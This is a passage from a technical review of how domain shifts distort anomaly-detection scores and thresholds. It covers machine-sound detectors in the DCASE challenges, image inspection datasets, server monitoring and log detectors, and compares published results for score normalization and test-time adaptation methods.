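A(X) = (1 / DK) · Σₖ min{D_s(ψₖ, r(ψₖ)), D_t(ψₖ, r(ψₖ))}

D_s uses the spread of errors on source clips, and D_t uses the spread on target clips. As before, ψₖ is a vector from the clip and r(ψₖ) is its reconstruction. Suppose the errors in one band have a spread of 1 unit in the source domain and 3 units in the target domain. A healthy target clip with an error of 3 is three spreads from normal by D_s but only one by D_t, so it scores 1. A faulty source clip with the same error also scores 1, because the formula does not take into account which domain a clip came from.

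On the 2022 evaluation data, averaged over three training runs, the change raised the source AUC from 65.2% to 66.5%, the target AUC from 51.2% to 55.6% and the partial AUC from 53.4% to 56.2%. Most of the gain came from the toy car and the gearbox, which both improved in the source domain too. On the gearbox, the source AUC rose from 71% to 85% and the target AUC from 60% to 77%. Better alignment alone would not raise both AUCs, so the new distance must also have separated faults from healthy sounds more clearly.

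The gains depend heavily on the machine. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2023 Challenge Task 2* reports that the same repair lowered the target AUC on the 2023 toy train from 57.0% to 42.5%. In 2026, it made the baseline worse overall on the new machines.

### Standardizing scores in each domain

Another repair puts both domains on a common scale by subtracting an average and dividing by a spread. Saengthong and Shinozaki (2024), in *Deep Generic Representations for Domain-Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection*, measure a clip's distance d_s to the nearest source reference and its distance d_t to the nearest target reference. They standardize each distance and keep the smaller result:

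A(x) = min{(d_s − μ_s) / σ_s, (d_t − μ_t) / σ_t}

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances to each set of references. The researchers tested the change with embeddings from BEATs, the pretrained audio model that the 2026 winner also used. On the 2023 evaluation data, it lowered the source AUC from 84.8% to 80.1%, but raised the target AUC from 60.8% to 77.2% and the partial AUC from 61.2% to 64.8%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used whichever BEATs layer gave the best result for each machine.

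Wilkinghoff and colleagues note that the published implementation calculates μ and σ from the scores of the whole test set, which an operator who must judge each clip as it arrives does not have. Half the clips in a DCASE test set are also faulty, whereas faults are much rarer in a plant. In the earlier Gaussian example, where healthy clips centre on 0 and faults on 2, a half-faulty test set has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. An alarm threshold one standard deviation above the mean is then a raw score of 2.41, which gives false alarms on 0.8% of healthy clips. If the engineer calculates the statistics from a plant with almost no faults, the same rule sets the threshold at a raw score of 1 and gives false alarms on 16%.

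Training clips are the obvious alternative, but only ten come from the target domain. The mean of ten scores is typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, which can turn an intended false-alarm rate of 10% into 5.5% or 17%.

When Wilkinghoff and colleagues took the statistics from training clips, the results got worse. Mkrtchian, however, found that standardizing with training clips raised the official score from 55.8 to 58.7 on the 2025 evaluation machines, but made almost no difference on the development machines. Mkrtchian left each training clip out of the references while scoring it, so no clip could match itself. This may explain the disagreement, though the two experiments also used different embeddings and datasets.

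### Evening out the number of reference clips

If healthy target clips score high because their references are sparse, an engineer can add references. SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) creates artificial ones by interpolation. It picks a target reference y and one of its nearest target neighbours y′, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and adds the point

y + u · (y′ − y)

SMOTE places every new point on a line between two recorded clips. It can therefore fill the gap between two motor speeds if the embeddings of intermediate speeds lie in between, but it adds nothing beyond the range of the ten recordings.

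Saengthong and Shinozaki instead blend each target clip with its nearest source clips, using 90% target and 10% source. Without standardization, this raised the target AUC from 60.8% to 68.9%. Adding it to standardization raised both AUCs slightly and barely changed the partial AUC.

The opposite approach thins out the source domain. It groups the 990 source clips into clusters, for instance 16, and keeps only the cluster centres as references, so source references become sparse too. For both approaches, the engineer must know which references belong to which domain. SMOTE must also be repeated for every new target condition.

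### Dividing by the spacing around a reference clip

Local-density normalization needs no domain labels. It compares the distance from a new clip to a reference clip with the distances from that reference to its own neighbours. If a reference is isolated, a healthy clip can be expected to lie some way from it. Wilkinghoff and colleagues define a ratio form and a difference form:

Ratio: A(x) = min over y of D(x, y) / s(y)

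Difference: A(x) = min over y of [D(x, y) − s(y)]

The spacing s(y) is the sum of the distances from y to its K nearest neighbours among the reference clips. With K = 1, it is the distance to the nearest one. The program can calculate every s(y) in advance, so scoring a new clip takes hardly any longer.

In an invented example with K = 1, the source reference S has a neighbour at distance 0.10, and the target reference T has its nearest neighbour at 0.30. All other references are too far from the test clips to affect the result.

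| Test clip | Distance to S | Distance to T | Plain score | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, source | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Faulty, source | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Healthy, target | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Faulty, target | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

No single threshold works for the plain scores, because the healthy target clip (0.33) scores higher than the faulty source clip (0.25). After normalization, a threshold of 1.5 for the ratio or 0.10 for the difference classifies all four clips correctly.

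The order of the steps affects the score. For example, a healthy target clip might lie 0.30 from S and 0.33 from T. Finding the nearest reference first and then dividing by that reference's spacing selects S and gives a score of 3.0, which raises an alarm. Dividing each distance first and then taking the minimum gives 1.1. The local outlier factor (LOF), an older density-based method, also chooses neighbours by unscaled distance.

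The repair can hide a fault. Suppose a faulty source clip in the same example lies 0.25 from S, as before, but only 0.39 from T. Its ratio score falls from 2.5 to 1.3 and its difference score from 0.15 to 0.09, so it falls below both thresholds. This happens because an isolated reference lowers the scores of all clips near it, including faulty ones.

### Gains in the target domain and losses in the source

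Wilkinghoff and colleagues tested these repairs on the 2022 to 2025 DCASE data with five embedding models. One was a network they had trained to tell machines and their settings apart, and another was an average of ten such networks. The other three (OpenL3, BEATs and EAT) were general audio models used without further training. Each figure below is a harmonic mean of AUCs and partial AUCs, averaged over the five models.

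| Repair | Source | Target | Both domains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Thinning the source to 16 centres | 62.1% | 55.6% | 59.2% |
| SMOTE | 63.9% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 59.5% | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| Standardization within domains | 61.9% | 58.9% | 61.4% |
| Local density, difference | 62.4% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| Local density, ratio | 61.0% | 60.8% | 61.5% |

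Every correction raised the target score and lowered the source score. The ratio form nearly equalized the scores of the two domains but lowered the source score by four points. The difference form lowered the source score less and had the best mixed score. Standardization came within 0.6 points of that mixed score but needed statistics from the whole test set. Wilkinghoff and colleagues consider none of the three clearly best on performance alone, and they prefer their own method because it judges each clip independently and needs no domain labels.

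The mixed score weights both domains equally, which suits a benchmark better than a plant. For a machine that spends 90% of its time in the source condition, weighting the table's source and target scores by time gives 63.8% with no repair, 62.2% with the difference form and 61.0% with the ratio form, so by this rough measure both repairs make detection worse. Based on the table, the difference form scores the same as no repair when the machine spends about a quarter of its time in the target condition, and the ratio form does so at about a third.

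But some of the loss in the source domain may be harmless, because an offset between domains inflates DCASE's source AUC. In the earlier example, removing the offset of 1.5 lowers that AUC from 0.96 to 0.92, even though no source fault becomes harder to separate from healthy source clips. The average scores can't show how much of the four-point loss is harmless in this way.

### How many neighbours, and how strong a correction

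Averaging over more than one or two neighbours usually made results worse, although it should give a steadier estimate of spacing than a single distance. Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute this to references outside the local cluster. With ten target clips, each has only nine possible target neighbours, so at K = 16 at least seven neighbours must come from the source domain. The distances jump once the neighbourhood extends beyond the cluster, and the average no longer describes the spacing around the reference.

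Their remedy is to find this jump and stop there. Across five datasets and five embedding models, plain nearest-neighbour scoring averaged 62.9%, local-density normalization with two neighbours averaged 65.9%, and stopping at the jump averaged 66.1%. The last gain is only 0.2 points, so the main benefit of the remedy is that the engineer no longer has to choose K carefully.

The best K also depends on the performance measure. *Keeping the Balance* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported good results with K = 8 or 16 neighbours under a simplified measure. With K = 16, a single model's score on the 2023 evaluation data rose from 72.3% to 73.8% in the source domain and from 59.0% to 62.7% in the target domain. The same group later recommended K = 1 under the official DCASE measure.

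Matsumoto, Fujimura and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting Bias in Anomaly Scores via Variance Minimization*, let the data decide how strongly to correct. They use the difference form with a weight α:

A(x) = min over y of [D(x, y) − α · b(y)]

Here b(y) is the average distance from y to its K nearest neighbours, and α = 0 means no correction. The program uses the α that makes the scores of normal clips vary least. This α is the covariance between the plain scores and b, divided by the variance of b, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the plain scores against b.

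On the 2023 evaluation data, one version of their network had an official score of 57.0% without correction, 65.3% with the ratio form at K = 8 and 67.4% with the fitted weight. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the fitted weight because it omits the ratio form at K = 1. Fitting α to the test clips themselves gave the best results in most cases, but this again requires collecting clips from both domains before the first decision.

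On the 2021 data, the corrections often did worse than no correction. For one group of pumps, the AUC fell from 87% without correction to 67% with the ratio form and 44% with the fitted weight. Matsumoto and colleagues found one training clip far from the rest, with many faulty clips near it. Because that training clip was so isolated, the corrections lowered the faulty clips' scores, as T did for the hidden fault in the example above.

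### Changing the scoring rule and nothing else

Detectors usually differ in both their networks and their scoring rules, so comparing their results rarely shows which difference mattered. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Scoring Backends Matter More Than Pooling*, kept one BEATs network fixed and combined four scoring rules with three ways of condensing a clip's successive moments into one embedding (the average, the maximum and a compromise between them). Across the seven development machines of 2023, changing the scoring rule moved the target AUC by 13.8 points on average, while changing how the clip was condensed moved it by 3.2.

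The table compares plain nearest-neighbour scoring with the paper's version of local-density normalization. It gives each method's average detection rate at false-alarm rates up to 10%, calculated from the partial AUCs using the rescaling explained earlier.

| Machine | Source AUC, plain → normalized | Target AUC | Faults detected at low false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 86.2% → 32.4% | 55.7% → 86.3% | 22.1% → 11.7% |
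| Valve | 62.5% → 58.8% | 46.5% → 52.4% | 9.8% → 3.9% |
| Bearing | 71.4% → 68.6% | 58.5% → 69.8% | 17.0% → 25.6% |
| Gearbox | 73.1% → 67.2% | 61.6% → 65.5% | 18.0% → 16.4% |
| Slide rail | 82.9% → 78.7% | 68.4% → 68.6% | 15.0% → 28.2% |
| Toy car | 75.4% → 64.2% | 45.0% → 55.9% | 7.5% → 6.7% |
| Toy train | 73.1% → 73.6% | 56.4% → 55.9% | 3.4% → 7.0% |

Normalization raised the target AUC on six of the seven machines but lowered the detection rate at low false-alarm rates on four. On the valve, the average of the two AUCs rose from 54.5% to 55.6%, while the detection rate fell from 9.8% to 3.9%, which is worse than guessing. This can happen because normalization can improve the ranking of most clips while moving a few healthy ones to the top, which lowers the partial AUC.

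The fan is the most extreme case. Its source clips cluster unusually tightly, with 11 directions accounting for 90% of the variation in its embeddings, compared with at least 40 for every other machine. The source references are therefore very close together, and dividing by the distance between them turns slight variations among healthy source clips into high scores.

No new threshold could recover this loss, because the AUC fell within the source domain itself. The published source AUC averages two cells, neither of which can exceed 100%. An average of 86.2% before normalization therefore means that the AUC within the source domain was at least 72%, and an average of 32.4% afterwards means that it was at most 65%. A similar reversal appeared on the 2025 fan, with a source AUC of 34% and a target AUC of 66%. Zhou and Wang's version picks the nearest reference before dividing and averages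 over five neighbours, so the collapse may be milder with the version Wilkinghoff and colleagues recommend.

Combining the rules avoided much of this damage. Zhou and Wang standardized the scores from each rule using the training clips and took the lowest of the four, so a clip counts as anomalous only if all four scores are high. Across the seven machines, this method had the same target AUC as local-density normalization (63.3%) but a higher source AUC (69.6% compared with 58.8%). On the fan, the detection rate at low false-alarm rates rose to 43%. Zhou and Wang also tried the average and the maximum of the four scores, which did worse on the target domain, so their choice of the minimum rests partly on the same test results. The check on later data covered only two machines.

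### Changing the network instead

If the embeddings of a healthy winter motor and a faulty summer motor coincide, rescaling cannot separate the two motors. Domain mixing and domain classification, the two approaches teams used in 2022, change the training to prevent the embeddings from coinciding.

Mixing trains the network on blends such as λ · x_s + (1 − λ) · x_t, where x_s is a source clip, x_t is a target clip and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixing did worse than classification in 2022, and Dohi and colleagues suggest this may be because the blends were poor imitations of real target sound. Classification, however, may fail on target conditions missing from the training data.

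Training by classification also depends on informative labels. In 2024, DCASE withheld attribute labels for some machine types and gave some machines their own background noise. A network can identify these machines from the background noise alone and learn nothing about the sound of the machine itself. Wilkinghoff and colleagues averaged ten networks trained by classification. This average scored 72.4% on the 2023 evaluation data, compared with 67.6% for BEATs embeddings used without further training. On the 2024 evaluation data, it scored 56.5% and BEATs scored 62.4%. All four scores include local-density normalization, so rescaling did not make up for the poorer embeddings.

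A related approach tries to separate the effects of attributes, such as speed, from signs of a fault. Dohi, Endo and Kawaguchi do this with a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns complicated data into simpler variables. They force some of these variables to represent the machine's physical parameters and calculate the anomaly score from variables that don't change with those parameters.

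*Disentangling Hierarchical Features for Anomalous Sound Detection Under Domain Shift* (Guan, Tian et al., 2025) uses gradient reversal. A small classifier learns to predict a clip's attributes from the embedding, and the main network receives the classifier's gradient with its sign flipped, so it learns to remove attribute information. Later layers then bring back the distinctions between sections and attribute groups in a more controlled form.

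On the 2022 development data, adding gradient reversal raised the source AUC from 77.5% to 84.6%, the target AUC from 61.7% to 72.4% and the partial AUC from 61.1% to 68.8%. None of the rescaling methods above improved all three by so much. But Guan and colleagues chose the best-performing strength of each training signal separately for each machine type, which an engineer without recordings of faults cannot do. Two domain-mixing methods in the same comparison had slightly higher target AUCs, at about 74%.

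The review *Handling Domain Shifts for Anomalous Sound Detection*, also led by Wilkinghoff, rates the options by effort and effect. Retraining for each domain takes the most effort and is highly effective. Changing only the score takes very little effort but has little effect, because a shift that distorts the embeddings also distorts any score based on them. The review notes that engineers can combine the two, since most rescaling methods work with any embedding.

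### False alarms at a threshold fixed in advance

Nearly all of these experiments report AUC and partial AUC. A higher target AUC suggests that scores are better aligned or that faults are easier to tell from normal clips, but it does not measure the false-alarm rate at a threshold set on training clips.

Mkrtchian measured that rate directly on the 15 machines of the 2025 challenge. The method converts each score into a rank among healthy scores from the same domain, after guessing the domain. A setting m controls how far the ranks for each domain move towards a common ranking for both:

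c_g(a) = (n_g · ĉ_g(a) + m · ĉ_pool(a)) / (n_g + m)

Here ĉ_g(a) is the share of healthy clips in domain g that score below a, ĉ_pool(a) is the same share for both domains together, and n_g is the number of clips in domain g. At m = 0, each domain is ranked separately. As m grows, the result approaches the original order of the scores, which the 990 source clips dominate.

Mkrtchian set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate without using any faulty clips. The gap between the source and target false-alarm rates averaged 31 percentage points with the plain scores and 16 with separate rankings. With separate rankings, the false-alarm rate was about 21%, roughly twice the intended 10%. If that is the average of both domains, a 16-point gap means roughly 13% in one and 29% in the other. At 360 clips an hour, those rates would produce about 47 and 104 false alarms an hour. Mkrtchian attributes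 the excess to differences between training and test recordings.

Individual machines differed widely from the average. On the seven development machines alone, the gap in false-alarm rates widened, mainly because of the toy car. Of the faulty toy cars, 99% scored above the 90th percentile of healthy source clips, but only 6% scored above the highest of the ten healthy target clips. Their scores therefore looked unremarkable when the program ranked them among the target clips. The target AUC rose from 59% to 85%, but the source AUC fell from 76% to 35%. The problem would remain even if the program guessed every domain correctly.

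Equal false-alarm rates are also not enough by themselves, since a detector that gives every clip a random score has them too. Mkrtchian had a milder version of this problem with the difference form at K = 16, where the subtracted sum of 16 distances is so large that it swamps the distance to the new clip. The scores were well balanced between domains but barely useful for detecting anomalies, with an official score of 49.7 on the evaluation machines.

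An engineer also has to choose a repair before seeing any faults on the new machine, and results on other machines are a poor guide. In the 2025 data, local-density normalization in its ratio form lowered the official score on the development machines from 58.7 to 56.5, so a team choosing by that score would have rejected it, but it raised the score on the evaluation machines from 55.8 to 61.0. Across 45 combinations of methods and settings, the rank correlation between development and evaluation scores was 0.06.

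Mkrtchian instead holds back some healthy training clips, discards the methods that do worst on the development machines, and chooses from the rest the method whose scores differ least between domains, as measured by the KS distance. The rank correlation between this balance between domains and the evaluation score was 0.54 in 2023, −0.10 in 2024 and 0.81 in 2025. Only the 2025 result held up after allowing for the fact that many of the methods are similar. In 2023 and 2024, using separate rankings for every machine (m = 0) did at least as well as choosing by balance.

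## Tests on images, sensor streams and computer logs

Changes in conditions also raise the scores of healthy inputs in detectors for photographs, server monitoring and logs. But few studies of these detectors measure how well a threshold set beforehand performs after such a change. Most instead report an AUC computed within each condition, or the best F1 score that any threshold could reach on labelled test data.

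The studies also differ in where the shift comes from. In a synthetic shift, a program alters the data, for instance by adding noise to a photograph. In a staged shift, researchers change the real conditions on purpose, as the DCASE organizers do with machine speeds. A natural shift happens while a system is in ordinary use. Synthetic and staged shifts make it clear why scores change, but only natural shifts show how much they change in practice.

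### Photographs with a new background, lighting or viewpoint

AeBAD-S is a set of photographs of aero-engine blades with a deliberate domain shift. Detectors train on 521 normal photographs. Some test photographs match the training conditions, and the others have a new background, new lighting or a new viewpoint. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) reports 490 normal and 1,149 defective images in the test set.

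The highest published AUC on AeBAD-S is 91.0%, reported in *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026). The method removes the effects of lighting and background from a detector's measurements. A frozen, pretrained vision network describes each patch of a photograph with 768 numbers, and a second network, trained only on normal photographs, learns to reproduce that description. The difference between the two descriptions, called the residual, is large where a patch looks unfamiliar. To find out how a change of conditions affects the descriptions, a program alters the brightness, colour and background of normal photographs, records how the 768 numbers change, and keeps the 32 main directions of change. When the detector inspects a new photograph, it removes the parts of the descriptions that lie along those directions and scores what remains.

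Deleting the 32 directions could easily delete the defects too. On AeBAD-S, these directions held 42.0% of the residual energy (the squared size of the residual) in defective patches and 42.1% in normal patches. Random directions would hold about 4%. Cao and colleagues conclude that direction cannot separate the effect of lighting from a defect. Deleting the directions nevertheless raised the AUC from 86.7% to 90.5%, and a better way of estimating them added another half point.

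The gain may come from deleting more residual energy where conditions have changed. Normal patches lost 40% of it in the unshifted photographs, 44% under new lighting and 52% with a new background. The larger loss with a new background should bring the scores of those normal images closer to the scores of unshifted ones. A shared threshold needs this, but the published results do not include a false-alarm rate at any threshold.

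The 91.0% does not measure it either, because it is the average of four AUCs, one for each condition:

| Condition | AUC | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| New background | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| New lighting | 91.7% | 91.2% |
| New viewpoint | 86.0% | 92.1% |
| Average | 91.0% | 91.3% |

As in the earlier Gaussian example, an offset between conditions would leave all four AUCs unchanged. It would not change the F1 scores either, because each condition gets its own best threshold, chosen with the test labels. The F1 scores are also high partly because 70% of the test images are defective. A detector that flags every image would have an F1 score of about 82%, while PatchCore, a widely used nearest-neighbour detector, scored 84.3%.

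Other detectors' AUC falls far more than NFAD's on the blades. PatchCore's AUC is 99.1% on MVTec AD, the standard set of factory photographs, and 68.5% on the blades in AeBAD-S. For Dinomaly, a reconstruction method, the AUCs are 99.7% and 80.3%. The domain shift cannot be the only reason for these drops, because the two datasets show different objects. Even on blades photographed under the training conditions, NFAD's AUC is only 90.6%, lower than with a new background or new lighting.

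Synthetic shifts avoid the problem of comparing different objects. Cao and colleagues altered the test images of VisA, another set of product photographs, and found that deleting the 32 directions made no difference on clean images but added up to 5.9 points of AUC when the contrast changed. It also helped with Gaussian noise, which the program had not used to find the directions. *ShiftSplit-AD*'s protocol bears more directly on thresholds. It alters only the normal test images, so AUC falls when the shift raises their scores. Thai and Nguyen's corruption test is still the most direct evidence on false-alarm rates at a threshold set on clean images.

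### MVTec AD 2 and its paired lighting tests

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck et al., 2025) presents eight inspection tasks with more than 8,000 photographs, including transparent objects and very small defects. Its design is well suited to studying thresholds. According to MVTec, which publishes the data, one hidden test set shows scenes under regular lighting and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so any difference between the two results comes from the lighting.

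Teams also have to commit to a threshold, because the main measure is an F1 score over pixels, which requires a verdict on each pixel. *RoBiS* (2025), an entry in the challenge built on this dataset, has results on both test sets:

| Measure | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score over pixels | 51.00% | 46.52% |
| F1 score over whole images | 79.62% | 79.86% |
| AU-PRO (how well the scores outline defects, with no fixed threshold) | 67.25% | 59.65% |

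The pixel F1 score fell by 4.5 points and AU-PRO fell by 7.6. Since AU-PRO needs no fixed threshold, the detector must have become worse at outlining defects, and a badly placed threshold may not have contributed to the drop in F1.

The steady F1 score over whole images is compatible with a large rise in false alarms. In the Gaussian example, with equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs, a threshold set for 5% false alarms in the source domain gives an F1 score of 0.76 there and 0.80 in the target domain, while the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 44%. F1 rises because the same offset that causes the false alarms also pushes more anomalous inputs over the threshold.

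How a threshold is chosen matters as much as its score. *SuperAD* (2025), another challenge entry, picked the threshold with the best F1 score on the public test set, which has labelled defects and, according to MVTec, includes every lighting condition. An engineer with only normal photographs taken under one lighting condition could not do the same. *SuperADD* (2026), an entry from the following year, used scores on the public set to judge the method, but not to set thresholds for each product automatically.

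The official scores combine all lighting conditions, but *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares each condition with regular lighting for two versions of one detector. For the simpler version, the AUC fell by 2.6 points in underexposed photographs and by 5.1 and 6.7 points under two other changes of lighting, but rose by 0.7 points in overexposed ones. The normal and defective images came from the same condition, so these AUCs cannot reveal an offset. Each product also has only 4 to 12 normal images per condition, too few to measure false alarms well. With four images, the false-alarm rate can only be a multiple of 25%.

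*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) cites MVTec AD 2 as an example of how static thresholds can fail when imaging conditions change. It also warns that 150 normal images cannot guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. By the arithmetic used earlier for conformal thresholds, that guarantee requires 299 normal images with no false alarms, and a new set of 299 after each change of lighting.

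On some datasets the threshold hardly matters because the scores barely separate normal examples from anomalies. *Kaputt* (2025) is a large dataset for detecting damaged items. No anomaly detector tested on it had an AUC above 56.96%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection was difficult partly because the items and their poses varied and there were few photographs of each item undamaged.

### Thresholds that differ between products

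Two products may need different thresholds even when the lighting stays the same. McIntosh and Albu (2026), in *BAAF*, found this while working out how to remove unlabelled defects from a training set. Their program splits the training photographs of one product into, say, four groups and trains a detector on each. Each detector scores the photographs it has not seen from 0 to 1. The program then fits two bell curves to the scores, one for normal photographs and one for the rest, and sets the threshold where the curves cross. It discards photographs that most of the detectors score above the threshold.

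McIntosh and Albu plotted the fitted curves for all 15 product classes of MVTec AD. They found that the thresholds differ significantly between classes and judged that one fixed value would not perform well. They give plots but do not list the thresholds, so the size of the differences is hard to state. The crossing point depends on the defects in the data as well as on the normal photographs, so an engineer who sets φ from normal scores alone might find larger or smaller differences.

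Products with the same AUC can have very different margins for error. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) measures how far the average defect in MVTec AD scores above the average normal image, in standard deviations of the normal scores. The gap is 50.5 for bottles and 23.1 for leather, though the detector has an AUC of 1 on both. If new lighting raised all normal scores by 25 standard deviations, the average normal leather image would score above the average leather defect seen under the old lighting, while the average normal bottle would be only about halfway to the average bottle defect.

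These are differences between products, and a factory nearly always knows which product is on the line, so it can keep a separate threshold for each. Neither study changes the conditions for a single product, so neither shows whether a threshold set for bottles still works under a new lamp.

### Servers and software under changing workloads

In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains*, Jacob and Diao (2025) studied monitoring data from Spark, a system that spreads data processing over many computers. Their main dataset, Exathlon, records 93 runs of ten Spark applications. Exathlon's creators injected 97 faults, such as a failed process or competition for processor time, into 34 of the runs. They also deliberately varied the memory limits, the number of worker processes and the rate of incoming data between runs. Jacob and Diao treat each combination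 of these settings as a domain.

One of the injected faults is a burst of incoming data, which makes each batch take longer to process. The resulting delay is abnormally long for that run but ordinary for runs with other settings. Suppose a small job normally takes one second per batch, a large job takes ten, and a burst slows the small job to five. A delay threshold low enough to catch the burst also raises an alarm on every batch of the healthy large job. The winter and summer motors in DCASE pose the same problem.

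Jacob and Diao compared 13 existing detectors and plotted their scores for normal training records, normal test records and anomalous test records. The normal test records tended to score higher than the training records, and their scores overlapped with the anomalies' scores. This gap between training and test scores was wider for detectors that modelled the training data more precisely. An engineer who set φ at the 90th percentile of the training scores would therefore get the most false alarms from the detectors that fit the training data best, although the plots do not give a false-alarm rate.

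DIVAD has two encoders, which are networks that compress a record into a few variables. One learns to represent the run's settings, with the help of a classifier that predicts the domain from its output. The other is meant to capture only what stays the same across domains. A record's anomaly score is higher when its values for this second set of variables are less probable under their distribution in the training data. In the plots, normal training and test scores lie much closer together than with the older detectors, which is necessary for a threshold set on training data to work on test data.

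The published measure is the peak F1 score, the highest F1 that any threshold reaches on the labelled test data. DIVAD's best configuration scored 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the best of the older detectors. Both scores are the best of many configurations, so an operator who cannot compare settings on labelled faults should expect lower scores from either method.

Jacob and Diao also tested DIVAD on a natural shift, using the Application Server Dataset, which holds records from 12 servers at a large internet company, with 19 measurements every five minutes. They trained on 11 servers and tested on the twelfth, and repeated this for each server. DIVAD's peak F1 score beat that of the best older detector on 11 of the 12 servers, but its median over all configurations was higher on only seven. Peak F1 again relies on a threshold chosen with the test server's own labels. The experiment therefore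 shows that a detector can rank faults on an unfamiliar server, but it doesn't show that a threshold set on the other 11 servers would work there.

### Detectors that adapt while running

A detector can also follow the drift by updating itself as new data arrives, which researchers call test-time adaptation. Kim, Park and Choo (2023), in *When Model Meets New Normals*, did this for sensor streams in two steps. The program first keeps a running estimate μ of each sensor's level. After each window of readings with average m, it sets

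μ ← γ · μ + (1 − γ) · m

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the estimate moves. The program subtracts μ from the readings before the autoencoder reconstructs them, so a lasting change of level stops looking unfamiliar after a while. Then it retrains the network a little on the new data, using only the time steps whose score lies below the alarm threshold.

Without such adaptation, the thresholds can be extremely wrong. On WADI, a water-distribution testbed with 123 sensors, the highest score a detector called USAD gave its training data was 0.225. The threshold that produced its published F1 score on the test data was 585.845, about 2,600 times the value an engineer would get by setting φ at the highest training score. But USAD's AUC on the same test was only 0.53, so even the right threshold would not have made it useful.

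Adaptation raised the AUC of a simple autoencoder from 0.485 to 0.624 on WADI and from 0.367 to 0.971 on one series from Yahoo's services. It made no difference on credit-card transactions, where the data barely shifted. Much of this data comes from real spacecraft, servers and web services, so the shifts are natural. However, Kim and colleagues picked several of the series because they contained large shifts, including two of the 28 machines in a server dataset, so their results show that severe drift occurs in practice but not how often it does.

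The experiment on one spacecraft series also separates ranking from thresholding:

| Version | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.645 | 0.263 |
| Subtracting the running level | 0.799 | 0.221 |
| Retraining only | 0.640 | 0.019 |
| Both | 0.801 | 0.440 |

Subtracting the level improved the AUC by 15 points but lowered the F1 score. Adding retraining then doubled the F1 score and barely changed the AUC. Kim and colleagues write that they set thresholds from training statistics, but the USAD threshold on WADI came from test scores, so some of the F1 scores may not reflect thresholds fixed in advance.

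#### How a slow fault becomes normal

The running level μ follows all readings, including those the detector has just flagged. Kim and colleagues chose this because a detector that ignored flagged readings could never follow a large change in normal behaviour. However, this means μ also follows the readings during a fault.

Suppose a bearing normally runs at 60 degrees, γ is 0.9, and the detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 5 degrees from μ. A fault then heats the bearing by half a degree per window. The estimate μ lags behind the readings, but the gap levels off at γ/(1 − γ) = 9 times the rise per window, or 4.5 degrees, so the detector never raises an alarm. After 100 windows the bearing is at 110 degrees, whereas a fixed limit of 65 degrees would have raised an alarm in window 11. A sudden jump of 6 degrees raises an alarm for only one window, since the gap is 5.4 degrees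 in the first window and 4.9 in the second.

Retraining can also teach the network to treat a fault as normal. The network learns from every time step that scores below the threshold, so a fault too weak to raise an alarm becomes part of its training data. If a shift has already pushed healthy scores above φ, the filter excludes those time steps and the network never learns the new normal behaviour. A plant can reduce these risks by setting a fixed limit on μ, which an engineer changes only after checking the machine.

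Kim and colleagues also tested their method on AnoShift, a benchmark of network traffic with natural drift. Detectors train on traffic from 2006 to 2010, and the test data runs to 2015. The deepSVDD detector had an AUC of 0.870 on traffic from 2011 to 2013 and 0.345 on traffic from 2014 and 2015. In those last two years, normal traffic usually scored higher than attacks, which no threshold can fix. Adaptation raised a simple autoencoder's AUC on the latest traffic from 0.208 to 0.424, which is still worse than guessing. They assume that most incoming data is normal, but the published precision figures suggest that roughly nine in ten of the latest records are attacks. The assumption therefore probably fails there, and the running level may well follow the attacks.

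*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a detector that, unlike a one-class detector, learns from labelled attacks as well as normal traffic. When traffic changes, the system labels the new records itself and trains on them. It improved the F1 score by up to 11.72% over an earlier method that relies on manual labels. The same risk remains, because a new attack that resembles normal traffic would still enter the training data with the label "normal".

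A detector can instead adapt only to data that a person has checked. *SPARC* (2026) corrects a photograph-based detector for each incoming lot of products, using a few images verified as normal. It improved detection broadly on datasets with engineered shifts, but gave smaller and mixed changes on two datasets without them. Because someone must inspect each lot, the method suits a factory that changes lots once a day better than a network whose traffic changes by the minute.

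### RankShift and the Thunderbird logs

The most complete set of threshold results outside machine sound comes from computer logs. *RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a Microsoft detector that tracks the mix of events in a log instead of their number. Suppose a login service records 100 failed sign-ins every minute, and one address's share of them rises from 2% to 30%. The total stays at 100, so a monitor that only counts failures would miss the change.

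RankShift compares the share pᵢ of each kind of event in a time window with its share qᵢ in a normal reference period:

X = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

In the example, the suspicious address contributes (0.30 − 0.02)² / 0.02 = 3.92 to a score of 4.00, so an operator can see which address caused the alarm. Dividing by qᵢ makes the score very sensitive to events that used to be rare. In an experiment with synthetic anomalies, Ahmed moved events between categories without changing the total. The AUC was 0.787 when the events went to rare categories and 0.398 when they all went to common ones. In the latter case, the altered windows usually scored lower than the originals.

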